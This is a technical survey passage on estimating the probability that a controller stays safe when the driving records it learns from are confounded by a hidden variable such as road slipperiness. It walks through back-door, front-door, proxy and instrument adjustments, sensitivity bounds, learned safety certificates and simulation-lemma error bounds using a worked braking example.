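By Bayes' rule, the first formula is the second with P(w|x,u) in place of P(w|x). The two agree if the drivers ignored w or if w does not affect the next state. Researchers in causal inference write P_on(x'|x,u) as P(x'|x,do(u)), where "do" means someone sets the action from outside.

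Suppose a road is slippery half the time. Drivers brake gently 90% of the time when the road is dry and 10% of the time when it is slippery, and otherwise they brake hard. The table gives the probability that a stop is safe.

| Action | Dry | Slippery | In the records | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Hard braking | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Of 10,000 recorded stops, 5,000 use gentle braking. All 4,500 gentle stops on dry roads are safe, as are 300 of the 500 on slippery roads, so the recorded safety rate for gentle braking is 4,800 out of 5,000, or 0.96. A controller that cannot detect the road surface brakes gently on both surfaces equally often, and its gentle stops are safe at a rate of only 0.80. The records also make gentle braking look safer than hard braking, when the reverse is true. Skilled drivers braked gently mostly on dry roads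 and hard mostly on slippery ones, which makes gentle braking look safer than it is and hard braking look more dangerous.

The error grows over an episode. For ten gentle stops, the records give a safe probability of 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, while the true one is 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Both figures follow the model in assuming that w depends on the past only through x, which here means that the surface is drawn at random again at every step. Real roads tend to stay slippery for a while. If one surface lasts for all ten stops, the true probability is 0.50, because half of the roads are dry throughout, but a learner that corrected every step perfectly would still estimate 0.11.

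### Why weights on visible states and actions do not help

Given only the visible state, drivers brake gently half the time. For a controller that always brakes gently, the ordinary importance weight is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for a gentle stop and 0 for a hard one. The weighted estimate is 4,800 · 2 / 10,000 = 0.96, the same as the uncorrected value. Estimates that use ratios of state visitation have the same problem, because the flow equation treats the recorded next states as fair samples of what the action leads to.

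A ratio of transition models would work. Safe gentle stops would get a weight of 0.80/0.96 ≈ 0.83, and failures a weight of 0.20/0.04 = 5. But learning that ratio with classifiers requires transitions from the online system, so the controller would already have to be driving.

### Weighting by the missing variable

If someone had recorded the slipperiness, the fix would be simple. Each transition gets the weight

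P(w|x) / P(w|x,u)

which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a gentle stop on a dry road and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for one on a slippery road. The 4,500 safe dry stops now count as 2,500 and the 300 safe slippery ones as 1,500. That makes 4,000 safe stops out of a total weight of 5,000, or 0.80.

This is the back-door adjustment. A back-door path is a connection between the action and the next state that starts with an arrow into the action, such as the one from slipperiness to the driver's foot. Wang and colleagues require that the recorded variables block every such path and that the action not influence them. The second condition rules out adjusting for how far the car slid, for example, because that depends partly on the braking. The records can omit some of what drivers noticed, as long as the recorded variables block the paths. The controller does not need to observe w when it is deployed.

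The correction makes the estimate less precise. The mean squared weight among the gentle stops is 2.8, so 5,000 of them give about as much precision as 1,800 unweighted stops. The correction also requires that drivers sometimes took the action at every value of w. Jing and Nakahira give an example that violates this requirement. The confounder has two equally likely values, and one action is always safe under the first but safe with probability 0.1 under the second. The operator never takes that action under the second value, so the action's recorded probability of being safe is 1, while its online probability is 0.55. Measuring the confounder perfectly would not have helped, because the weight for the second value would be 0.5/0, which is undefined.

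*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the adjustment on a simulated engine whose hidden grade affects both how fast it wears and whether the operator keeps or replaces it. Kept engines deteriorate with probability 0.6 per period in the records, but the true probability is 0.5. Here the records make keeping an engine look worse than it is, because operators kept the faster-wearing engines more often. The policy's true value was 5.34. The uncorrected estimate was 4.75, and recording the grade and adjusting for it gave 5.36.

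### The front-door adjustment

When the confounder isn't recorded, an analyst can sometimes use a mediator, a recorded variable m that lies between the action and its consequences. Suppose the log includes brake pressure. The driver looks at the road and presses the pedal gently or hard. The pump is imprecise, so a gentle press produces light pressure 80% of the time and strong pressure otherwise, and a hard press produces strong pressure 80% of the time and light pressure otherwise. Strong pressure is always safe, and light pressure is safe on a dry road but only with probability 0.5 on a slippery one. These figures reproduce the earlier table.

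The front-door formula is

P_on(x'|x,u) = Σ P_off(m|x,u) · [Σ P_off(u'|x) · P_off(x'|x,u',m)]

with the outer sum over m and the inner one over all actions u' that drivers took. Every term comes from the records:

| Brake pressure | Safe after a gentle press | Safe after a hard press | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the same light pressure, stops are much safer after a gentle press than after a hard one. The pedal affects safety only through the pressure, so this difference comes from the road. A hard press usually means the surface is slippery. Drivers use each press half the time, so averaging the two columns equally gives the right mix of roads. A gentle press leads to light pressure 80% of the time, so its estimated probability of a safe stop is 0.8 · 0.75 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.80.

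The formula depends on three assumptions, which Wang and colleagues state in terms of paths in a causal diagram. In the braking example they amount to the following:

1. The pedal affects the next state only through the pressure. This fails if a hard press also flashes the hazard lights and the driver behind reacts.
2. Given the visible state, nothing unrecorded influences both the pedal and the pressure. An anti-lock system violates this, because it releases pressure on slippery roads, where drivers also press harder.
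3. Given the visible state and the pedal, nothing unrecorded influences both the pressure and the next state. The anti-lock system violates this as well.

If the anti-lock system always reduced the pressure to light on slippery roads, gentle braking would be safe with probability 0.75, but the formula would give 0.77, slightly overestimating its safety.

### Mediators in an evaluation of ride discounts

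*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) turns the front-door adjustment into a weight, the probability of the recorded mediator under the new policy divided by its probability given the recorded action. For the controller that always brakes gently, a record with a gentle press keeps a weight of 1. A hard press that produced light pressure gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one that produced strong pressure gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average over all 10,000 stops is again 0.80. The hard presses, which ordinary importance weights would discard, supply the missing information about slippery roads.

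For long records, Shi and colleagues multiply this weight by a ratio of visited states and combine the result with a learned value function. Their estimator needs a correct model of the mediator. With that model, it converges to the right value if the visit ratio is correct, or if the value function and the model of recorded actions are both correct. In their simulations, its error shrank as the data grew, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Estimators that ignored confounding remained badly biased, even when the mediator was included in the state.

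The method was then applied to a week of orders from a ride-hailing company in one city. The action was offering a customer a 20% coupon, and the mediator was the final discount on the ride. Staff sometimes intervened during storms or concerts, but the data included neither the weather nor the events. One policy offered coupons to half of all customers at random. The other offered them to 70% of customers where idle drivers far outnumbered requests and to 30% elsewhere. This method estimated the second policy's advantage over the first at 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.23. The standard method gave an estimate of −0.96, with an interval from −2.07 to 0.14.

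Nobody ran the two policies side by side, so the true difference is unknown. Shi and colleagues had expected the second policy to do better, and they take the result's agreement with that expectation as support. The argument for their first assumption is more convincing. Customers see only the final discount and not which promotion produced it, so the coupon can hardly affect them except through that discount. A mediator for driving would need an equally good argument, which is hard to find because modern brakes themselves respond to the road.

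### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the confounder without revealing it completely. Suppose the log shows whether the wipers were on, and they were on in 80% of slippery moments and 20% of dry ones. Using the wipers in place of the road surface in the back-door formula lowers the estimate only from 0.96 to 0.93.

An analyst who knows those two percentages can make a much better estimate if the wipers depend only on the road surface. The wipers were on in 26% of gentle stops. If a share s of these stops was on slippery roads, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.26, so s = 0.1. The wipers were on in 80% of the failures, so all the failures happened on slippery roads. Gentle braking therefore failed in 200 of 500 slippery stops and in no dry ones. Across all the records the wipers were on half the time, so half of the roads were slippery, and the estimated success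 rate of gentle braking across all roads is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.80.

The percentages are usually unknown, so proximal causal inference uses a second proxy instead. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the method involves finding a "bridge function" that recovers the policy's value from the distribution of the proxies.

*Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) uses the recorded states and actions as proxies for the hidden variable w. Every failed gentle stop must have been on a slippery road, as were one in sixteen of the safe ones. Given such probabilities, the method averages the policy ratio π(u|x) / b(u|x,w) over the likely values of w. For the controller that always brakes gently, the ratio is 1/0.9 on a dry road and 1/0.1 on a slippery one. The average is 1.67 for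 a safe gentle stop and 10 for a failed one. The 4,800 safe stops then contribute 4,800 · 1.67 / 10,000 = 0.80.

Bennett and colleagues put these averaged ratios into the flow equation to find how often the new policy visits each state. They then weight the recorded rewards to keep the worst-case error small over a class of reward functions. They tested the method on a three-state problem and a ten-by-ten grid, each with a two-valued confounder. Their estimate approached the true value as the number of trajectories grew. Four other methods converged to wrong values, even though each received guesses of the confounder drawn from the same probabilities.

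That comparison used the true probabilities, which is a large advantage, because anyone who knows how likely it is that a safe stop happened on a slippery road already knows much of what the evaluation is meant to find out. Bennett and colleagues leave fitting a model of these probabilities to other work. In their tests, the error rose gradually when the model was slightly wrong or when the confounder depended on its previous value. Their method estimates long-run average reward, so it would need further changes to estimate the probability of a first failure.

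### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that changes the action, affects the next state only through that action and is unrelated to the confounder. A fleet operator could create one by having the dashboard suggest gentle braking at random moments. If the suggestion makes gentle braking ten percentage points more common on both surfaces, the share of all stops that are gentle rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the share that are both gentle and safe rises from 0.48 to 0.56. The extra gentle stops are therefore safe with probability 0.08/0.10 = 0.80.

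This works because the suggestion influences drivers equally on both surfaces. If drivers followed it only on slippery roads, the same calculation would give 0.60, the safe probability for slippery roads alone. An estimate based on an instrument applies to the cases in which the instrument changes someone's decision, and extending it to all cases requires a further assumption. An operator would also have to accept some extra risk, because the suggestion leads to more gentle braking on slippery roads.

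### What the records cannot test

The records cannot confirm the assumptions behind any of these methods. In the brake-pressure example, the road surface might play no part and the pedal might affect safety directly. At light pressure, a gentle press might be safe with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.55, while strong pressure is always safe. The records of pedal, pressure and outcome would then be identical to the earlier ones. The front-door formula would still give 0.80 as the safe probability of gentle braking, but the true value would be 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.96. Choosing between the two values requires knowledge of how brakes work, because more data would fit both explanations equally well.

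The alternative is to calculate a range instead of a single number. Without assumptions about the confounder, the range is very wide, because half of the recorded stops were hard and nobody knows how they would have ended with gentle braking. If all of them had failed, the safe probability would be 0.48, and if none had, it would be 0.98.

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow the range by limiting how strongly the confounder can influence the action. Their limit Γ applies to odds. If the odds of gentle braking are 2 to 1 when the confounder has one value and 1 to 1 when it has another, Γ must be at least 2. A value of 1 means no confounding. For one decision with a safe or unsafe outcome, the worst case for the hard stops is that gentle braking would have been safe with probability

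p / (p + Γ(1 − p))

where p is the recorded safe probability, here 0.96. Averaging this with the 0.96 for the gentle stops gives the lower bound. A cruder method divides the whole weighted estimate by Γ.

| Limit Γ | Lower bound for gentle braking | Cruder bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 81 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

In the example, the odds of gentle braking are 9 to 1 on a dry road and 1 to 9 on a slippery one, so the true Γ is 81. An analyst who set the limit at 10, thinking it generous, would report a probability of safety of at least 0.83, above the true 0.80. The bound's accuracy depends on the choice of Γ, which Namkoong and colleagues say must come from experts, such as the doctors who made the recorded decisions.

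With continuous states, their method learns the worst case by regression, with a loss that penalises overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates. They tested it on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with at most five decisions per patient. Only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, was confounded. Policies that gave antibiotics immediately were truly better. In data generated with Γ = 5, the new bounds supported this conclusion for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6, while the cruder bounds supported it only up to 1.75. In a second simulator, of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard estimate favoured the worse of two treatment plans at Γ = 2. The new bounds correctly showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage.

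Confounding at every decision is much harder to handle. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin toss decides whether the episode goes well and also slightly shifts the operator's choice at every decision. With Γ = 2, the operator chooses the first of two actions 59% of the time in good episodes and 41% of the time in bad ones. After ten decisions, an episode in which the operator always chose the first action is 32 times as likely to be good as bad. Importance weighting therefore estimates that the policy "always take the first action" succeeds with probability 0.97, when the true probability is 0.5.

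That coin stays the same for the whole episode. If the confounder takes a fresh value at each step, as in the model of the slippery road, an analyst can apply the worst case inside the recursion, one step at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes later methods of this kind. In the braking example, a limit of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54 on the probability that ten gentle stops are all safe, compared with the uncorrected estimate of 0.66. With the true limit of 81, the lower bound falls to about 0.005. This bound is valid, since the true probability is 0.11, but it is too low to justify approving a controller.

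For a fleet, the cheapest way to deal with the hidden variable may be to fit a few cars with a road-friction sensor. If the sensor captures what the drivers were reacting to, the engineers could use those cars' records to measure how strongly the surface influences braking, instead of guessing Γ. Those records would also include the missing variable, so the engineers could apply back-door weights to them directly.

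## Learning a safety function for online control from confounded records, 2024 to 2026

The back-door and front-door adjustments correct the probability of a single transition. A controller needs the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode after each action it could take, and a rule for when to reject an action. Research on learning functions that estimate this probability began with systems that have no hidden variables.

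### Learning the safe probability with help from physics

The stopped process turns the safe probability into a value function, which standard reinforcement learning can estimate. But the only reward is a 0 or a 1 at the end of the episode, so most steps give the learner very little information. When Hoshino and Nakahira trained an ordinary deep Q-network (a neural network that predicts Q for every action) on this reward, it often failed to find a safe policy.

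They supplied the missing information from the equations of motion. Take a system with one state variable, drift f and noise σ, and write τ for the time left. Its safe probability now must equal the average safe probability of the places it could reach in the next instant. In the limit of very short instants, this gives a differential equation:

∂V/∂τ = f · ∂V/∂x + ½σ² · ∂²V/∂x²

V is 1 everywhere in the safe region when no time is left, and 0 at the region's edge at all other times. Training minimizes the sum of three errors: the network's error on sampled transitions, in this equation, and at the boundaries. The equation lets the network use the known boundary values to estimate V in states that the learner has rarely or never visited.

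The test system has two state variables and an unstable resting point, and one variable must stay between −1 and 1 for two units of time. With the equation, the network found safe policies from fewer samples. It also accurately estimated the probability of staying safe for two units from episodes of only 1 or 1.5 units, which contained fewer violations. Without the equation, shorter episodes made the estimates worse.

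Training a network to satisfy the equation can also produce a poor solution. The derivatives of a constant are zero, so any constant satisfies the equation, and a network can reduce its error by predicting nearly the same value everywhere. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) shows that this happens when the equation dominates training. Its newer method learns from sampled trajectories first and introduces the equation gradually. The method also covers a broader problem, the probability of reaching a target before entering an unsafe region. One test uses a drifting car with eight variables, including time, which is usually too many to solve on a grid.

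All this requires f and σ to describe the system in use. If an engineer fitted f to a confounded log, the learned V could satisfy the equation perfectly and still describe the offline statistics rather than that system.

### Rewriting the records

Jing and Nakahira start from the confounded log. As far as they know, they are the first to build a safety certificate with causal reinforcement learning, which corrects for confounders. They call the shift between offline and online statistics "spurious" because the physics has not changed.

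Their Algorithm 1 prepares the data. For each recorded trajectory, it does the following:

1. Copy the states up to and including the first violation.
2. Repeat that unsafe state until the end of the episode.
3. Attach the number of steps left to every state.
4. Keep the recorded actions as they are.

Suppose a car's recorded speeds are 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, and the limit is 3. The rewritten trajectory holds the speed at 4 after the violation, giving speeds of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps left. The real car ended under the limit, but the rewritten trajectory ends in violation and earns no reward. The last recorded actions no longer match the rewritten speeds, which is harmless because no action can change the state after the process stops.

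The algorithm assigns no weights, so the rewritten data still follow the offline statistics. In the earlier braking example, a learner that averaged these data would estimate the probability that gentle braking is safe at 0.96 instead of 0.80.

Each transition is also paired only with the number of steps left when it was recorded. The dynamics in this model do not depend on time, so a learner could reuse each transition for every number of steps left. This would help when the log contains few dangerous states.

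### The correction in the learning equation

The learner moves to online statistics when it computes values. Jing and Nakahira illustrate this with a mediator, such as the brake pressure in the earlier example, and assume that the state, action, mediator and hidden variable are all discrete.

The learner first estimates Q_M(x, k, u, m), the average value of the next state among records with state x, k steps left, action u and mediator m. It does this by regression, choosing the function Q_M that minimises

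Σ [V(x_{t+1}, k − 1) − Q_M(x_t, k, u_t, m_t)]², summed over all recorded steps, with k = H − t

The recursion starts from V(x, 0), which is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. After each regression, the learner updates V with the front-door formula:

V(x, k) = Σ π(u|x) · P_off(m|x,u) · P_off(u'|x) · Q_M(x, k, u', m), summed over u, u' and m

Here u is an action of the policy π, and u' is an action the drivers took. Averaging over u' restores the right mix of dry and slippery roads. For a policy that brakes gently half the time and hard half the time, the formula correctly gives a 0.875 probability that one stop is safe.

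The certificate also needs Q for each single action, and here the paper contains an error. It computes

Q(x, k, u) = Σ P_off(m|x,u) · Q_M(x, k, u, m), summed over m

This uses only the records in which the drivers themselves chose u, so the confounding returns. For gentle braking it gives 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.96, the uncorrected value. Jing and Nakahira justify the formula by saying that, given the state, action and mediator, the next state has the same distribution offline and online. This does not hold in the braking example, where a stop after a gentle press and light pressure is safe with probability 0.95 in the records but 0.75 online, because the drivers pressed gently mostly on dry roads.

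The repair is to average over the drivers' actions, as the formula for V already does:

Q(x, k, u) = Σ P_off(m|x,u) · P_off(u'|x) · Q_M(x, k, u', m), summed over u' and m

This gives 0.80 for gentle braking and 0.95 for hard braking. An engineer can detect the error without knowing the true values, because the average of Q under π should equal V. The paper's formula gives an average of 0.935, while V is 0.875.

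### The certificate

Most safety certificates try to keep the state inside a safe set at every step. No action can guarantee that if the noise is unbounded, and small risks add up, as they do in the two-state system. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) proposed keeping the long-term safe probability within a desired range instead, which they call "probabilistic invariance". The controller only has to look one step ahead because the safe probability already accounts for later steps. They assume that the controller observes the state accurately. Jing and Nakahira extend the idea to systems with hidden variables and require that no action lower the expected safe probability.

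An action u passes their certificate if

Q(x, k, u) − Σ π(u'|x) · Q(x, k, u') ≥ 0, with the sum over all actions u'

The policy π is now a reference policy that the engineer chooses. The controller starts with a proposed action, perhaps from a neural network trained for speed or comfort, and takes the closest action that passes the safety test.

The action with the highest Q always passes, because an average cannot be larger than the largest value in it, so there is always at least one allowed action.

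The expected safe probability also never falls. Q(x, k, u) is the expected value of V at the next step after action u, and the average of Q under π is V(x, k). An action that passes therefore satisfies

E[V(x_{t+1}, k − 1)] ≥ V(x_t, k)

Averaging over all the states the controller might have reached, and repeating this for each step, gives E[V(x_t, H − t)] ≥ V(x₀, H) for every t, where the expectation is over the stopped process. After a violation, both sides of the inequality are zero, so it still holds.

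These proofs assume that Q is correct. The next table shows the results for the braking example when the reference policy chooses gentle and hard braking equally often.

| Formula for Q | Gentle braking | Hard braking | Average under the reference policy | Action that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.935 | Gentle |
| Averaged over the drivers' actions | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.875 | Hard |

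With the paper's formula, the certificate forbids braking hard, the safer action, and requires braking gently. Over ten stops, with the surface redrawn for each one, always braking gently is safe with probability 0.11, compared with 0.26 for choosing at random and 0.60 for always braking hard. The theorems are correct, but a controller built from the formula would not have the safety they guarantee.

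### Which policies the guarantee covers

Jing and Nakahira state the guarantee for a certified controller followed by a reference policy. It assumes that the reference policy would stay safe from the starting state with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated risk. Then, for any time t, if the controller acts for the first t steps and the reference policy acts for the rest, the probability of being safe from t to the end is at least 1 − ε.

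This describes the reference policy alone at t = 0 and the controller alone at t = H. At t = H, however, the stated event is only that the final state is safe, so a car could break the speed limit halfway through and still count as safe.

The proof establishes a stronger result, that a controller satisfying the certificate at every step completes the whole episode without a violation with probability at least 1 − ε. This follows because the final state of the stopped process is safe only if no violation has occurred. This is the guarantee an engineer would want, and it does not require handing control to the reference policy.

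The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference policy. In the braking example, the guarantee is only 0.26 over ten stops if the reference brakes at random, although the certified controller would always brake hard and achieve 0.60. Using the safest policy as the reference raises the guarantee to 0.60. But the average of Q under that policy equals the highest Q, so only the safest actions pass and the controller has almost no choice of action.

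An action also fails the certificate if it lowers the probability of safety, even when that probability would stay above the required level. For example, if the required probability is 0.80 and the current one is 0.99, an action that lowers it to 0.95 fails.

The guarantee is an average over episodes, calculated from the starting state. In an unlucky episode, the safe probability may drop to 0.30. The certificate then requires only that the next action not lower it further on average, so an allowed action always exists. A rule requiring 0.80 in every state would sometimes leave the controller with no allowed action.

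### The driving simulation

Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car whose position and speed are whole numbers. Its acceleration can range from −3 to 1. A hidden slipperiness between 0 and 3 weakens braking and acceleration, and the simulation redraws it at each step from a distribution that depends on the position. The speed limit is 3 in the first four positions of every ten and 5 in the others. Episodes last H = 10 steps, and the tolerated risk is 0.2.

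The reference policy chooses among the five accelerations at random. The controller takes the highest acceleration that passes the certificate. In 100 runs of 100 trajectories each, the controller kept the safe probability above 0.8, as the theorem predicts. A controller based on a barrier function, using the offline statistics, failed to keep it above 0.8.

A barrier function is a score that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In this comparison, the score lies between −1 and 1, and an action passes if the expected score at the next step is at least 0.01 times the current score, minus 0.5. According to Jing and Nakahira, these settings would guarantee the same 0.8 probability of safety if the statistics were correct.

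That is hard to reconcile with the condition. Suppose an action takes the car to position 2, where the speed limit is 3, and its speed there is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The chance of a violation is 60%. But the expected score is about −0.17, well above the threshold of about −0.5, so the action passes even with perfect knowledge of the online statistics.

In this simulation, the offline statistics would also often make a controller more cautious. At position 3 and a speed of 2 or 3, the slipperiness is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The simulated drivers accelerate 20% of the time when it is 0 and 1% of the time when it is 1, so 95% of the recorded accelerations happened on the less slippery surface.

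| Action | Average effect on speed in the records | Average effect online |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate (1) | +0.97 | +0.67 |
| Brake lightly (−1) | −0.87 | −0.67 |
| Brake as hard as possible (−3) | −2.29 | −2.50 |

The records overstate the effect of accelerating and understate the effect of hard braking, and both errors make the car look faster than it would be. Only light braking looks safer than it is. The barrier controller's violations are therefore more likely due to the loose threshold than to the hidden variable. Separating the two explanations would require running both controllers with the same statistics, or running the certificate with an uncorrected Q.

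Jing and Nakahira also gave the certified controller an unbiased estimate of its Q function instead of having it learn the function from records, arguing that existing causal methods can provide such an estimate. The simulation therefore tests the certificate but not the rewriting, the regression or the faulty formula for Q, and it does not show how many records the method needs.

Learning Q from this car's records would be harder than the paper suggests. The natural mediator is the acceleration that reaches the wheels, which is the chosen action plus a random error of −1, 0 or 1. It affects the speed as the front-door formula requires, and the error is independent of the road. But the formula also requires the outcome for every combination of action and mediator, and a driver who chooses −3 never produces a positive acceleration at the wheels. More episodes will not fill this support gap.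 An analyst who had recorded the slipperiness could use the back-door adjustment instead, since the simulated drivers choose every action at least 1% of the time.

### When the hidden variable has a memory

The recursion for V relies on the model's assumption that the hidden variable depends on the past only through the visible state. This assumption may not hold for hidden variables that last longer than one step, such as a pedestrian's intentions, the load in a truck or the ice on a road.

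Suppose the surface in the braking example stays the same for a whole episode, and the first stop is safe but takes far longer than usual. The road is then almost certainly slippery, so another gentle stop would be safe with probability 0.60. The certificate would still use 0.80, which is too optimistic, because the car's current position and speed don't show how long the earlier stop took.

One remedy is to add recent history to the visible state, such as how strongly the car slowed when it last braked. Including more history makes the assumption more plausible, but the records then have to cover many more states.

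Another approach explicitly models the hidden state and how it changes over time. Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, use Bayesian inference, which starts from prior beliefs about the system and updates them with data. Their approach can represent a hidden state that persists, but unlike Jing and Nakahira's, it requires a prior and assumes polynomial dynamics.

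### Safety functions learned without a correction

Most work on learning safety functions from records does not correct for hidden variables. For example, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier function in *V-OCBF*, and Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn the set of states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. Their methods differ from Jing and Nakahira's in what they learn and in the transition model behind their theory.

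| Method | What it learns | Transition model in the theory | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and Nakahira | Safe probability for each action | Random, with a memoryless hidden variable | None (given an unbiased Q) |
| Tayal and colleagues | Barrier function | Deterministic, fully visible, with effects proportional to the action | Random steering and public robot data |
| Wang and Zhang | Set of states that can stay safe | Random for the ideal set, deterministic for recovering it from data | Random steering and public robot and driving data |

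Tayal and colleagues begin with a margin ℓ(x), such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in unsafe states. The barrier function B gives the worst margin that the system will meet if it acts as well as possible from now on:

B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max B(x')}, with the maximum over all actions

The records do not show the outcome of every action, so the learner cannot calculate this maximum directly. It approximates it with an asymmetric loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, to a degree set by a parameter τ. At 0.5 the loss is symmetric, and as τ approaches 1 the estimate approaches the best outcome recorded in similar states. When the controller is running, it uses the barrier function and a learned model of the dynamics to find the safe action closest to the one it would otherwise take.

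They tested this on a simulated vehicle that moves at a constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. Their method completed 98.3% of episodes safely, compared with 48.9% for imitating the recorded actions and 65.1% to 95.8% for the other six methods. Replacing the learned dynamics model with the true dynamics raised the rate to 99.5%. Using the learned dynamics to train the barrier function as well lowered it from 98.3% to 94.6%, which supports their decision to train that function on recorded transitions alone.

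With the lopsided loss, lucky outcomes raise the estimate just as good actions do. The two-state system has only one action, yet training the ten-step safe probability with τ = 0.99, on data that match the online statistics exactly, gives an estimate of 0.998 instead of 0.817. Tayal and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem on three simulated robots, where τ = 0.9 led to no violations but τ = 0.99 led to some. They chose 0.9 for their main robot experiments and do not regard the learned function as a verified certificate.

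Wang and Zhang learn a series of shrinking sets of states. They start with all the states that are safe now, keep only those where some action is certain to keep the system in the set, and repeat with the smaller set. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps. They prove that the sets converge to the states from which the system can stay safe forever.

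With recorded data, a neural network estimates how often transitions from a state are safe and end in the previous set. The method keeps the state if this share is at least 10%. It also keeps any recorded state that was followed by k safe steps, so a network error cannot remove it. A low threshold makes sense if transitions are deterministic, because a single success then proves that a safe action exists. Wang and Zhang's proof that the method recovers the right states from data also requires deterministic transitions.

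The argument fails when transitions are random. In the two-state example, a working system has a 98% chance of success at each step, so the method keeps it in the set in every round and classifies it as able to stay safe forever. But its chance of surviving 100 steps is 13%, and the exact definition would remove it from the set in the first round.

On a simulated car much like Tayal and colleagues' vehicle, where the dynamics really are deterministic, the learned set and a numerical reference overlapped by 99.3% (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). An earlier method that was given the true dynamics reached 99.1% but took about 65 times as long to train.

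Wang and Zhang then tested the method on 17 robot and driving tasks with a limit of 10 on the total cost per episode. It stayed below the limit on all of them and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods, at 4% of the limit on the robot tasks and 3% on the driving tasks. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, 4% of the limit is an average of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode, which is low, but as many as 40% of episodes could still include an unsafe step.

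None of these results show how the methods would cope with a confounder. In both vehicle tests, the steering in the data was chosen at random, so it could not depend on anything hidden. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn of a different problem, which is that filters built on a learned model of the world can confidently classify a dangerous situation as safe if the training data did not cover it. A confounder can mislead a learner even about situations that the data cover thoroughly.

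In the braking example, Wang and Zhang's controller accepts its preferred action only if the estimated chance of a safe continuation is at least 99%. The estimates from the records are 96% for gentle braking and 91% for hard braking, so neither passes. The controller then falls back on the action with the lowest predicted cost. It learned those costs from the same records, so it brakes gently, and one stop in five fails instead of one in twenty.

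## Bounding the error that reweighting leaves

Even after correction, the transition model behind a safety estimate never exactly matches the online transitions. Classifier estimates of the ratios are slightly off, confounding bounds depend on a guessed limit, and tyres keep wearing after the recording ends. If an engineer can bound the model's error at each step, a short calculation bounds the error in the estimated probability of staying safe.

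### From one step to a whole episode

The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In the two-state system, the probabilities of working and failing are 0.99 and 0.01 in the data and 0.98 and 0.02 online, so the total variation is 0.01.

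Suppose the assumed and true transition models differ by at most d in total variation after every state and action. Write V_off and V_on for the safe probabilities of the same policy under the two models. If the policy takes action u in a safe state x with k steps left, then

V_on(x, k) − V_off(x, k) = Σ P_on(x'|x,u) · [V_on(x', k−1) − V_off(x', k−1)] + Σ [P_on(x'|x,u) − P_off(x'|x,u)] · V_off(x', k−1)

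with both sums over x'. The first sum is an average of the gaps with one step fewer left, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The second is at most d in size, because V_off lies between 0 and 1. Each step therefore adds at most d, and the gap after H steps is at most H · d. Over ten steps in the two-state system this allows a gap of 0.10, and the true gap is 0.904 − 0.817 = 0.087.

Over 100 steps, the same formula gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the bound to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh and explain that it is so loose over long horizons because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. They instead track the overlap, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. At least a fraction 1 − d of the overlap remains after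 each step, so the gap after H steps is at most 1 − (1 − d)^H. This bound is 0.096 over ten steps. Over 100 steps it is 0.63, while the true gap is 0.23.

This bound is the tightest possible when only d is known, because a system that never fails in the data and fails with probability d per step online has exactly this gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how engineers train a simulator, since better analysis of the gap won't help. The second sum above suggests training the simulator hardest where its errors would move probability between safer and less safe states, since only those errors matter.

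### Why a small gap can be too large

Suppose the records give a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per ten-step episode, and d is 0.001. The bound allows a gap of 0.01, so the true failure probability could be about 100 times the recorded one. Ruling out anything worse than a doubling would require a d of about 0.00001, and no one can estimate a transition model that precisely from ordinary amounts of data.

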